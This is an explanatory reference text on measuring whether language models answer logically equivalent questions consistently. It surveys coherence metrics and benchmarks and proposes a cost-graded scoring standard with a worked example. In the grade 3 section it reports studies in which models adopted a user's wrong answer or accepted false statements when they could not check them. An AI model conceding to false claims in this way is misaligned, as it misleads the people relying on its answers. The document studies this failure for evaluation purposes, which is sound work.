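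Earlier models also did worse on planning tasks when the names were changed. In *PlanBench* (2022), GPT-4 solved 4.3% of tasks with misleading names and 2% of those with random names. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary tasks, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings for names.

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating computational difficulty from length. It paired NP-complete problems with similar ones solvable in polynomial time. For example, colouring a map so that neighbours differ is NP-complete with three colours but easy with two. Twelve models had to write a program for each problem. The descriptions averaged 391 words for the hard problems and 367 for the easy ones. The models solved 35.4% of the hard problems and 63.8% of the easy ones, while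 GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.4% and 94.4%.

Length can hardly explain a gap that large. But the paired problems have different answers, so this tests accuracy, not consistency. The model also only writes the program, and the tester's computer does the search. Giving the programs ten times as long to run raised the score on hard problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Crashes and other runtime errors made up 44.1% of the failures on hard problems, and nearly half of those errors came from malformed or cut-off code.

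Sayeedi and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each description to hide the type of problem while keeping the answer the same. This lowered accuracy by 29.6 points on the easy problems and 19.5 on the hard ones. We would expect a larger drop on the hard problems if hiding the type mattered more where more computation was needed, although accuracy on the easy problems started higher and so had more room to drop. The method kept rewriting until a panel of models failed, so ordinary rewording would probably lower accuracy less.

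### Holding length and letters fixed

None of these studies shows whether disagreement grows with the cost of an equivalence when length and the number of letters stay the same:

| Study | What it measures | Length fixed? | Letters fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wei and colleagues | judging equivalence | no | not applicable |
| Wei and colleagues | accuracy | no | no |
| Zhang and colleagues, five ratios | accuracy | no | yes |
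| Zhang and colleagues, disguised lists | agreement | no | no |
| Debnath and colleagues | success on equivalent forms | nearly | yes, but renamed |
| Sayeedi and colleagues | accuracy | nearly | not applicable |

In the test by Debnath and colleagues, the cost of recognising the equivalence hardly changes, so it can't show an effect of cost either. An experiment that could show one needs pairs that match in length and vocabulary and differ only in their shortest known proof. One way to make them is to add conditions that change nothing:

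1. Generate 400 random three-term conditions on 100 letters, and check with a solver that some rota meets them.
2. Find other three-term conditions that already follow from the list. Adding one of these doesn't rule out any rota.
3. Record the shortest proof found for each. Keep some with proofs of under 5 lines and some with proofs of over 300.
4. For the first version of a pair, repeat one of the original conditions. For the second, add a condition from step 3 instead.
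5. Ask the same question about both versions, such as "Could Ann be off on Monday?"

Every version now has 401 conditions of three terms each, on the same 100 letters. Each version should also take a similar amount of computation to answer, because 400 of the conditions never change. An extra condition can shorten the search a little, so the tester should measure the computation with a solver as well.

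The model should see both versions in one conversation so that it can compare them. Separate conversations are a useful control, in which the length of the proof should matter much less. The test also needs cases where the added condition does *not* follow from the original version and changes the right answer. Otherwise, a model could score perfectly by repeating its first answer.

If excess disagreement is higher for the pairs with long proofs, the computation needed to prove an equivalence matters in its own right. If excess disagreement is the same for both groups, the failures in earlier tests may have had more to do with the length or wording of the statements. Detecting a rise in disagreement from 10% to 20% would take about 200 pairs in each group.

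### Showing the model a proof

In the proof-shown condition, the tester shows the model a proof that the two versions are equivalent before asking the questions. For the pairs above, this is a numbered proof that the added condition follows from the other 400. If checking each line takes 30 tokens, checking a 300-line proof takes about 9,000, which fits within a budget of 20,000.

If the model's answers disagree without the proof but agree once it is given the proof, finding the equivalence was probably the obstacle, and the tester has some reason to excuse the original mismatch. If the answers still disagree, the difficulty of finding the equivalence no longer excuses the mismatch. The tester can then ask the model whether the proof is valid, to find out whether it failed to check the proof or checked it and didn't apply the result.

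Giving a model a proof is a strong hint that the versions are equivalent, so the test needs two controls. In one, the tester states that the versions are equivalent without proving it. In the other, the added condition doesn't follow, and the proof offered for it has one bad line. A model that checks the proofs it is given should reject the bad one, while a model that relies on the hint will accept it too.

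The proof also must not give away the answer. If two lists of conditions are both impossible to meet, refuting each one proves that they are equivalent, but it also reveals that the answer to both questions is "no". Separate Lean proofs of two theorems have the same problem. A proof that an added condition changes nothing avoids this problem, because it leaves open whether Ann could be off on Monday.

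None of the studies above gives a model a full proof of equivalence and then compares its two answers. The closest is a small case study in EquiBench. Li, Wei and colleagues took two equivalent GPU programs that o3-mini had judged correctly and made two altered versions of the second program, each missing a different one of two instructions that make parts of the program wait for each other. Either removal breaks the equivalence, but o3-mini still called both altered pairs equivalent. After a hint about the missing instructions, it judged both pairs correctly and explained what would go wrong.

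That is encouraging, but it involves only two pairs, and the hint pointed to a difference. One example is enough to confirm a difference, whereas a proof of equivalence has to cover every input.

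## Testing answers given as probabilities

When a model gives probabilities for both statements in an equivalence pair, we can measure how far its answers differ. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that the shop will make a profit this year, and 0.4 that it is false that the shop will not make one. If we treat these probabilities as market prices, as in logical induction, a bettor can sell a $1 share in the first statement for 60 cents, buy one in the second for 40 cents, and keep the 20-cent difference whether or not the shop makes a profit.

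A set of bets that wins in every possible case is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities allow no Dutch book exactly when they are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution over the possible cases produces them all. The most basic part of coherence is giving equivalent questions equal probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) calls this extensionality and treats it as a precondition for the rest of coherence, because bets pay out on events, not on the words that describe them.

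### The guaranteed gain in score

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a mismatch by how much someone who knows the questions are related could improve the forecaster's score, no matter how the questions resolve. It uses the logarithmic score, which gives a forecast of p a score of ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Scores are at most zero, and higher is better.

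Suppose the forecaster gives a and b to two equivalent questions, and someone who knows that they are equivalent replaces both answers with r. The gain is

$$2\ln r-\ln a-\ln b \quad\text{if the event happens,}$$
$$2\ln(1-r)-\ln(1-a)-\ln(1-b)\quad\text{if it does not.}$$

Raising r increases the first gain and reduces the second, so the guaranteed gain is largest when the two are equal. That happens when

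$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\sqrt{\frac{ab}{(1-a)(1-b)}}.$$

Putting this r back into either line gives the arbitrage metric for an equivalence pair:

$$V=-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{ab}+\sqrt{(1-a)(1-b)}\right).$$

If a and b are 0.6 and 0.4, the best r is 0.5. Each square root is about 0.490, and V is about 0.041 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If a and b are equal, V is zero.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is at least 0.01, which is roughly what answers of 0.5 and 0.6 produce. The same gap of 0.1 produces a larger V near certainty, where answers of 0.89 and 0.99 give 0.057.

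The metric doesn't account for how hard it is to discover that the questions are related. Suppose a model answers 0.5 when the manager asks whether any rota meets the 2,600 conditions, and 0 when asked whether Ann could both work and not work on Monday. V is then 0.69, nearly 70 times the threshold, even though 0.5 may be a sensible answer from a model that can't do the search.

### Allowing for noise

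Paleka and colleagues' second measure, the frequentist metric, compares the forecaster with an imaginary one that simulates the world n times and reports how often the event happened. Even a good simulator's answers would vary a little, with variance p(1 − p)/n. For an equivalence pair the metric is

$$v=\frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{a(1-a)+b(1-b)+0.001}},$$

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. With n set to 400 and a 99% confidence interval, a pair fails if v is above 0.129. Answers of 0.5 and 0.59 just pass, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.288.

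But n is a setting, the same for every model, so it doesn't measure how much a particular model's answers vary. To measure that, the tester has to ask both wordings repeatedly, as with yes-or-no answers. Excess disagreement, calculated from average squared differences instead of disagreement rates, then gives the squared gap between the model's mean answers to the two wordings.

### Tests of forecasters up to 2024

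In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 broke simple rules when forecasting, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. Their measures of violation differed between rules, which made the scores hard to combine. The arbitrage metric scores violations of all the rules on one scale.

Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write related questions from a set of base questions, used another model call to reject faulty ones, and put each question to the forecaster separately. The table lists their ten checks, with the share that OpenAI's o1-mini failed by the arbitrage metric on questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold:

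| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Pr(P) = Pr(Q) if P and Q are equivalent | 56% |
| Negation | Pr(P) + Pr(not P) = 1 | 58% |
| Consequence | Pr(P) ≤ Pr(Q) if P implies Q | 27% |
| And | Pr(P and Q) is within the limits set by Pr(P) and Pr(Q) | 24% |
| Or | Pr(P or Q) is within the limits set by Pr(P) and Pr(Q) | 48% |
| And–or | Pr(P) + Pr(Q) = Pr(P or Q) + Pr(P and Q) | 65% |
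| But | Pr(P or Q) = Pr(P) + Pr(Q and not P) | 60% |
| Conditional | Pr(P) × Pr(Q given P) = Pr(P and Q) | 41% |
| Chained conditional | the same rule for three events | 30% |
| Expected evidence | Pr(P) is the average of Pr(P given Q) and Pr(P given not Q), weighted by how likely Q is | 47% |

The failure rates include noise, because they weren't corrected for how much o1-mini's answers vary when it gets the same question again. They also can't be compared directly as measures of difficulty, because the "consequence", "and" and "or" checks allow a range of answers while the others require an equality.

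More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). Across forecasters, the correlation between the Brier score and the average arbitrage violation was 0.62 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.71 for the conditional check but only 0.57 and 0.13 for paraphrases, so disagreement between equivalent wordings was a poor guide to accuracy on the news questions.

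Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent by replacing them with the values an arbitrageur would choose. This reduced violations of the checks they corrected for, but did not reliably reduce violations of other checks or improve accuracy. They also point out that answering 50% to every question passes the paraphrase check.

### Forecasting models in 2025 and 2026

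Reports since then disagree about how much inconsistency remains. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found most models already reliable on simple structures, such as mutually exclusive outcomes. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to forecast news events. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that this training reduced arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, although it did not target consistency.

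In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found much larger differences between models. They asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with a separate query for each of 14 events. A program then found the most profitable Dutch book. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the two combined.

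Profit is measured per share bought or sold, so answers of 0.6 and 0.4 to an equivalence pair score 0.1, not 0.2. Average profits ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, though the models ranked similarly on both measures.

Andrews and Sarkar tested GPT-OSS-120B to look for causes of incoherence. Randomness explained little, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five runs. Incoherence rose when the events had more logical links between them, even with the number of events held fixed. It also rose when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. But it almost disappeared when the model was given all 14 events in one query. The model could evidently follow the links, so the difficulty of recognising them does little to excuse the mismatches between separate queries.

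*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven newer models on the rule behind the expected-evidence check. In a typical item, the model is given a news source's track record and estimates, in separate calls, how likely a claim is, how likely it is that the source is careful, and how likely the claim would be if the source were careful or careless. The first estimate should match the average of the last two, weighted by how likely each kind of source is. GPT-6.1 Sol missed by 1.5 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. The other models did worse, and the gaps grew when the claim combined several smaller claims.

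Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that persist from gaps that change with the wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 on a log-odds scale, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's persisted more. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, partly because two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

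Models that reasoned more were not more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent models used 4,400 to 7,200. This comparison is between different models, but Potash also found no link between reasoning length and coherence within a model across rewordings.

A mismatch can also come from training, regardless of computation. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) considers a body of text in which half the writers assert a claim and half deny it, and the asserters write 60% of the formal text and 40% of the casual text. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after a casual one. Wording in the training text was evidence about the writer, but a user's choice of wording is no evidence about the claim. More data of the same kind wouldn't close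 the gap. The example is idealised, so it shows how a mismatch could arise, not how much of it arises this way in practice.

### Why full coherence is expensive

A tester who knows that two statements are equivalent can check their probabilities with a single formula. Checking a whole set of probabilities is much harder, because the tester must determine whether any distribution over the rows of the truth table gives every statement its reported probability. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that this problem is NP-complete.

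Testing whether answers are coherent is hard because a fast test would also solve the satisfiability problem quickly. For example, if each of the rota's 2,600 conditions is given a probability of 1, the answers are coherent exactly when some rota meets all the conditions. Testing coherence is in NP because coherent answers to m questions never require positive probability on more than m + 1 rows of the truth table. Anyone can quickly check a list of those rows and their probabilities. There may be no evidence of incoherence that can be checked as quickly. A Dutch book is a short list of bets, but confirming that the bets win in every row may take another enormous search.

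Dragonevskiy restricts bettors to combining at most k statements, linked by a fixed set of inference rules. For any fixed k, checking whether such a bettor can profit takes polynomial time. But the test can miss a great deal. Each rota condition has three different letters and fails in one-eighth of the rows, so any seven conditions can hold together. A bettor limited to seven of them would find nothing wrong with a model that was certain of all 2,600.

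### Belief functions of limited depth

Baldi and Hosni instead change what a reasoner's degrees of belief have to satisfy. Their depth-bounded belief functions use D'Agostino's logics, which limit how many suppositions a reasoner can nest:

1. The agent divides a total weight of 1 among the statements it has information about.
2. It may split a statement into two cases, such as "yellow" and "not yellow", and divide the weight between them. At depth k, it can nest up to k splits.
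3. Its belief in a statement is the total weight of the cases from which level 0 steps derive that statement.

Suppose one-third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions. At depth 0, the agent's belief that the next ball will be yellow or green is 2/3, but its beliefs in yellow and in green are both 0. After one split, it may give each colour 1/3.

Ordinary probability is additive, which means that if two statements can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Baldi and Hosni guarantee this only in the limit, once the agent can make enough splits to settle every statement. Before then, additivity can fail even when the agent can see that the statements exclude each other. In the urn example, the agent can tell at depth 0 that a yellow ball isn't green, but it lacks information about the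 proportions.

For equivalent statements, the theory sets a standard that depends on how many nested splits are needed to derive each from the other. If each statement follows from the other at level k, the agent must believe them equally at depth k + 1. This assumes that the agent chooses splits that settle as many cases as possible, and that no case contains a contradiction that level 0 steps would miss. A conditional and its contrapositive follow from each other at level 1, so the agent must believe them equally from depth 2. The rota pair may need far more nested splits, in which case the theory doesn't require equal belief at low depths.

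Baldi and Hosni prove that, for a fixed depth, an agent can check in polynomial time whether some belief function of this kind fits a list of constraints, provided the agent uses the same splits throughout and takes them from parts of the given formulas. The method in their proof is practical only at very low depths. With 100 such parts, there are up to 100 combinations to try at depth 1, a million at depth 2 and $10^{14}$ at depth 3.

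A tester using this standard should ask for a range instead of a single probability. The lower end is the agent's belief, and the upper end is the weight of the cases that don't rule the statement out. For yellow at depth 0, the range is 0 to 2/3. Dragonevskiy restates Peter Walley's theorem that a set of ranges avoids a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of probabilities fits inside them. "Between 0 and 1" is therefore a safe answer to the rota question and to every other question, so the test also has to reward narrow ranges that turn out to be right.

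### Degrees of incoherence

Even if no bounded model can be fully coherent, making one more coherent may still be worthwhile. Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that approaching an ideal is worthwhile if it brings more of the benefits that make the ideal valuable. In papers from 2017 and 2018, Glauber De Bona and Staffel identify accuracy and protection from sure loss as two such benefits of coherence.

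The opening example shows both. The table gives the bettor's profit on one share of each statement, and the total squared error of the two answers, which is the same whether or not the shop makes a profit:

| Answers | Guaranteed profit | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 20 cents | 0.520 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 10 cents | 0.505 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |

The same holds for larger sets of answers. Moving them straight towards the nearest coherent set reduces the total squared error in every possible case. Finding that set can be as hard as the rota problem, so a bounded model may be unable to do it. But Dragonevskiy extends the result to partial repairs, in which a model enforces only the relations it can recognise and changes its answers as little as possible to do so. These repairs also reduce the total squared error in every case.

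The main objection is that reducing incoherence guarantees these benefits only if the answers move in the right direction. Answers of 0.9 and 0.9 to an equivalence pair are coherent, but if the event doesn't happen, they are much less accurate than the incoherent answers 0.2 and 0.1. Dragonevskiy trained models against a bettor that exploited their mismatches, and in half the runs the models settled on uninformative answers. Adding a training term that rewarded calibration fixed this.

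Another objection is that even the right repair can make a good forecast worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest repair makes both 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the repair made it worse. The total error for the two forecasts still falls in every case, but someone who needed only the first would have been better off without the repair.

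Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to repair inconsistent answers from a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. Replacing the answers with the nearest consistent ones removed all the violations they measured and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile the answers also removed all the violations but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. Their own method trains a small model to read the reasoning behind each forecast before adjusting it. It removed only 82% to 90% of the violations but improved the Brier score by 9.3%, more than either method that removed them all.

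There is also no single right way to combine incoherence across pairs into one score. Suppose model A answers nine of ten equivalence pairs consistently and gives 0.6 and 0.4 on the other, while model B gives 0.55 and 0.45 on all ten. Andrews and Sarkar's measure depends on the worst mismatch, so A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.05. Adding up Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric over the ten pairs reverses the order, with 0.04 for A and 0.10 for B. A tester should choose the measure before seeing the answers. The worst mismatch matters more to a user who might act on any one answer, and the total matters more to someone who relies on many.

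## A cost-graded standard and a worked scoring example

Under the standard below, the penalty for a mismatch depends on the pair's cost grade. With a uniform penalty, missing a contrapositive would count as much as missing an equivalence that takes a search through millions of rotas to detect. The standard is this reference's own proposal, not an established practice.

| Grade | What settles the equivalence | What counts against the model |
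|---|---|---|
| 1 | near-linear rewriting | all excess disagreement |
| 2 | a fast procedure within the budget | excess disagreement at the stated budget |
| 3 | a short proof that is hard to find | excess disagreement that remains once the tester shows the proof |
| 4 | no affordable proof known | opposite answers that the model claims to be sure of |

The tester does not penalize the model for missing a grade 3 equivalence when it works without help. The tester records every grade 4 mismatch, whether or not it counts. If the model gives a definite answer to one version and "I could not work it out" to the other, that is a mismatch in grades 1 to 3 but not in grade 4.

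The grades measure how hard an equivalence is to recognise, but a model may be able to give matching answers more easily by answering each version separately. A pair therefore counts as easy if each version is easy to answer alone, however hard the equivalence is to prove. For example, the tester scores the rota pair in grade 2 when the question supplies a complete rota to check. Difficulty also doesn't excuse an inconsistency if the model can state the equivalence from memory in a fresh conversation.

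In grade 1, each point of excess disagreement counts in full toward the score, and lower scores are better. The standard does not require perfect consistency even in this grade, because requiring it at every easy step would, over a long enough chain of steps, amount to requiring logical omniscience.

### Running the test

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide from the US standards institute, divides the work into defining objectives, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A cost-graded test breaks this into seven steps:

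1. Fix the purpose. Only a score for rationality excuses costly pairs, so a tester who wants to measure ability or reliance needs a different summary of the same data.
2. Generate the pairs. Include some that look equivalent but are not, and some questions with known answers.
3. Assign grades. Run the listed procedures on each pair and record how many steps each one takes.
4. Set the budget. This fixes the boundaries between grades 2, 3 and 4.
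5. Measure noise. Ask each version at least twice.
6. Run the test, then repeat the grade 3 pairs with proofs.
7. Report a curve by grade, with an interval for each point, before giving any combined score.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an evaluation network of nine countries and the EU, puts the purpose first because it affects every later step, including scoring. The guide also warns against adjusting prompts on the items that produce the final result. A tester with a program that generates pairs can easily avoid this by adjusting the prompts on one batch and reporting results on another.

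The tester should choose one budget for all the models, such as 20,000 reasoning tokens and no tools, and state it next to the score. This addresses the objection to grading that budgets grow with each model. If the budget followed each model's own limits, a small model would be excused for nearly everything, and a stronger one would lose points on pairs that the small one could miss without penalty. If a larger budget later becomes normal, the tester can publish a second curve at, say, 200,000 tokens and rerun the older models. The step counts from grading show which pairs then move into grade 2. NAAIMES adds that evaluators should name the provider, because two providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision.

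Noise also needs measuring for each model and type of question. Liu and colleagues put it at only 2.6% for Qwen3-Next-80B on their logic problems. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, compared repeated answers to one wording with answers to different wordings of the same question. On a test of common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B gave one right answer and one wrong answer 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same, and 17.2% of the time when it changed. Even when the models always chose the most probable next token, repeated runs differed in this way in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

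Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Setting the temperature to zero rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples the part of the variance that more runs can't reduce. Extra runs at the normal temperature work better. In a similar example, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half.

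Each conversation should show both versions of the pair, always in the same order, but ask about only one. The model then has the chance to notice the equivalence, and the tester can add a proof in grade 3 without changing anything else.

### Showing the proof in grade 3

A pair belongs in grade 3 only if checking its proof fits within the budget, so the format of the proof matters. In some solver logs, the checker has to search for the earlier clauses that justify a new one. The LRAT format, which *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes, lists them in the order in which the checker needs them:

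| Line | Clause | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann works or Ben works | condition |
| 2 | Ann works or Ben does not work | condition |
| 3 | Ann works | 1, 2 |

To check line 3, suppose that Ann does not work. Then, by line 1, Ben must work, which makes line 2 false, so Ann must work. Adding line 3 to the conditions therefore leaves them logically equivalent, and the reader can confirm this without a search.

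LRAT also permits steps that preserve satisfiability but don't follow from the earlier lines. The tester should leave these steps out of a proof that one condition follows from others, because they can rule out some of the possible rotas. The lists before and after such a step may therefore be equisatisfiable but not equivalent.

The tester runs each grade 3 pair with the two versions alone, with a bare statement that they are equivalent, and with the proof. A model that accepts the proof can give matching answers by always working from whichever version comes first, even if it can't tell which answer is right.

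Some evidence suggests that checking is easier for models than solving. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models judged proposed solutions to Sudoku and three-term satisfiability problems well, relative to how often they could solve such problems themselves. But this may not extend to long proofs, because checking those solutions only requires looking up values, while a model checking a 300-line proof could make an error on any line.

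*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared six models as judges of full proofs for competition problems. The smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than the frontier models, but up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. The wording of the instructions affected every model's accuracy. A tester should therefore repeat the runs that show the model a proof and try more than one set of instructions.

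Proof length may be part of the difficulty. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found that models often make local errors in proofs but reject the same inferences when shown them alone. If a model's answers still differ after it has been shown a valid proof, the tester can present the lines one at a time to find out whether the model rejects a particular step or accepts each step but fails to follow the full proof.

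When a model's answers agree after it is shown a proof, the model may have checked the proof or just gone along with it. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) measured how often models go along with a wrong claim, and how this depends on the work needed to check it. They gave eight models logic puzzles and then had a user insist on a wrong answer for three turns. A solver worked out the fewest clues needed to refute that answer, and each easy question was paired with a harder one that used the same puzzle and clues. The models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and in 29.7% when at least four were needed.

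Most of these concessions came from models that couldn't solve the problem. On the harder questions, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the problem and 3.5% of the time when they could. Neither of the two models Yang and colleagues retested gave in at maximum reasoning effort. *BrokenMath* (2025) found a similar pattern in theorem proving, where models accepted false statements more often when they couldn't solve the original problem.

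Grade 3 equivalences are hard to establish unaided, so a tester should most expect a model to accept a bad proof at this grade. The control with false proofs is therefore essential. If a model accepts most false proofs, its agreement after valid ones is little evidence that it can check proofs.

### Claimed certainty in grade 4

In grade 4 the model has no affordable way to prove the equivalence, but it can still avoid claiming to know more than it does. The tester can make the stakes explicit with a rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The prompt asks the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. A model with confidence p in its answer then expects

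$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

Under this rule, a model that gives opposite definite answers to the two versions earns at most 1 − 9 = −8 points for the pair, because at least one answer is wrong. The tester can see this without knowing the right answer. For the combined score, the simplest measure is the share of grade 4 pairs with opposite definite answers. The tester should not subtract noise from this share, because a model that is at least 90% sure of an answer shouldn't often give the opposite one on another run.

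Many models may fail this part of the test. Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked models how confident they were when filling gaps in proofs and found widespread overconfidence.

### Two invented models

Suppose that models A and B each answer 200 pairs in every grade, with two runs of each version, and that every answer in grades 1 to 3 is "yes" or "no". Each pair then has four answers. The tester takes the share of comparisons between the two versions that disagree, and subtracts the average disagreement between repeats. This leaves only three possible scores for a pair:

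- 1 if one version gets "yes" twice and the other gets "no" twice.
- −½ if each version gets one "yes" and one "no".
- 0 in every other case.

The negative score offsets the pairs that get opposite answers by chance. Averaged over many pairs, the scores give an unbiased estimate of excess disagreement. In grade 1, model A has 20 pairs that score 1 and 4 that score −½, for a total of 18. That is 9% of 200, so its excess disagreement is 9 points.

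The table gives the numbers of opposite and split pairs, followed by the excess disagreement with a 95% interval:

| Grade | A: opposite, split | A: excess | B: opposite, split | B: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 4 | 9 (4.7 to 13.3) | 42, 4 | 20 (14.2 to 25.8) |
| 2 | 53, 6 | 25 (18.6 to 31.4) | 46, 4 | 22 (16.0 to 28.0) |
| 3, no proof | 82, 8 | 39 (31.8 to 46.2) | 50, 4 | 24 (17.8 to 30.2) |
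| 3, proof shown | 13, 2 | 6 (2.5 to 9.5) | 38, 4 | 18 (12.4 to 23.6) |

The intervals use Miller's formula. The standard error is the standard deviation of the pair scores divided by the square root of the number of pairs, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For model A in grade 1, the standard deviation is 0.312, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval of 9 ± 4.3 points.

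Judging by their curves, the two models seem to have different faults. Model A is more inconsistent on equivalences that take more computation to find, and giving it a proof removes most of its grade 3 inconsistency, so its main problem seems to be finding the equivalences. Model B is about equally inconsistent in every grade, and the proof makes little difference. Its inconsistency more likely comes from wording or training, and a limited computation budget does little to excuse it.

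To combine the grades, let $E_g$ be the excess disagreement in grade g and $w_g$ its weight. The score is

$$S=\frac{\sum_g w_g E_g}{\sum_g w_g}.$$

With equal weights, model A scores (9 + 25 + 39)/3 = 24.3 and model B scores 22, so B looks better. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, model A scores (9 + 12.5)/1.5 = 14.3 and model B scores (20 + 11)/1.5 = 20.7, so A looks better.

The proof-shown result then enters with a weight of 1, because the model no longer has to find the proof. In grade 4, suppose that model A gives opposite definite answers on 6 of its 200 pairs and model B on 20, or 3% and 10%. These rates also get a weight of 1:

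| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, grades 1 to 3 without proofs | 24.3 | 22.0 |
| Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 | 14.3 | 20.7 |
| The same, with the proof-shown result added | 11.0 | 19.6 |
| The same, with grade 4 certainty also added | 8.7 | 16.9 |

Scores in different rows average different things, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

### How sure the ranking is

With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, model A's interval runs from 10.8 to 17.9 and model B's from 16.3 to 25.0. The interval for the difference between the models is 0.7 to 12.0 in A's favour, which excludes zero even though their separate intervals overlap. Under the flat mean, B leads by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from 2.6 points in A's favour to 7.3 in B's, so B's lead could easily be chance.

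Those calculations treat the two sets of results as unrelated, but both models answered the same pairs, and pairs that are hard for one model are often hard for the other. Miller recommends taking the difference between the models on each question and finding the standard error of those differences. If the models' pair scores have a correlation of 0.3 in each grade, the interval for A's lead narrows to 1.6–11.1. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to three or more models.

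A tester who can run only 200 pairs in total would have 50 in each grade, and the intervals would be twice as wide and less reliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations with 100 questions that 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If a model gives no opposite definite answers on 50 grade 4 pairs, for example, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never gives them.

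Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian model instead. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 7.1% for 0 out of 50, and from 1.4% to 6.4% for model A's 6 out of 200. It applies to simple proportions, so it suits the grade 4 rate. The scores in grades 1 to 3 can be negative, so for small samples a Bayesian model of the three possible outcomes would suit them better.

The number of pairs can also overstate the evidence. If a program makes four rewrites of each of 50 formulas, the 200 pairs are not independent, because a model that fails one pair may also fail the other three from the same formula. Miller found that allowing for such clusters could triple the standard error on a real benchmark. An increase that large would make model A's grade 1 result 9 ± 13, so it is better to make one pair from each formula.

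### Weights, cutoffs and proof systems

The weight of 0.5 for grade 2 is a matter of judgement. It reflects the chance that a model spends its budget sensibly and still runs short, since the best procedure for a computer may be awkward for a language model. A tester can find out how much the choice matters. If grade 1 has a weight of 1, grade 2 a weight of w and grade 3 without proofs a weight of v, model A has the better score exactly when

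$$3w+15v<11.$$

If v is 0, model B trails for every w up to 1, so the half weight doesn't affect the ranking. If w is 0.5, model B leads once v exceeds 0.63. The ranking therefore depends on whether the grade 3 mismatches are excused.

The boundaries between the grades are open to a similar objection. Under a 20,000-token budget, a model is penalised for inconsistency on a pair that needs 19,900 tokens but not on one that needs 20,100, although the two are about equally hard. This is the main reason to report the curve of disagreement against tokens needed, which readers who dislike the cutoffs can use instead of the combined score. The tester can also divide the grades more finely, for example by the number of rewriting steps. *SCRBench* (2026) found that models' accuracy at judging whether two programs were equivalent tended to fall as the number of changes between them grew.

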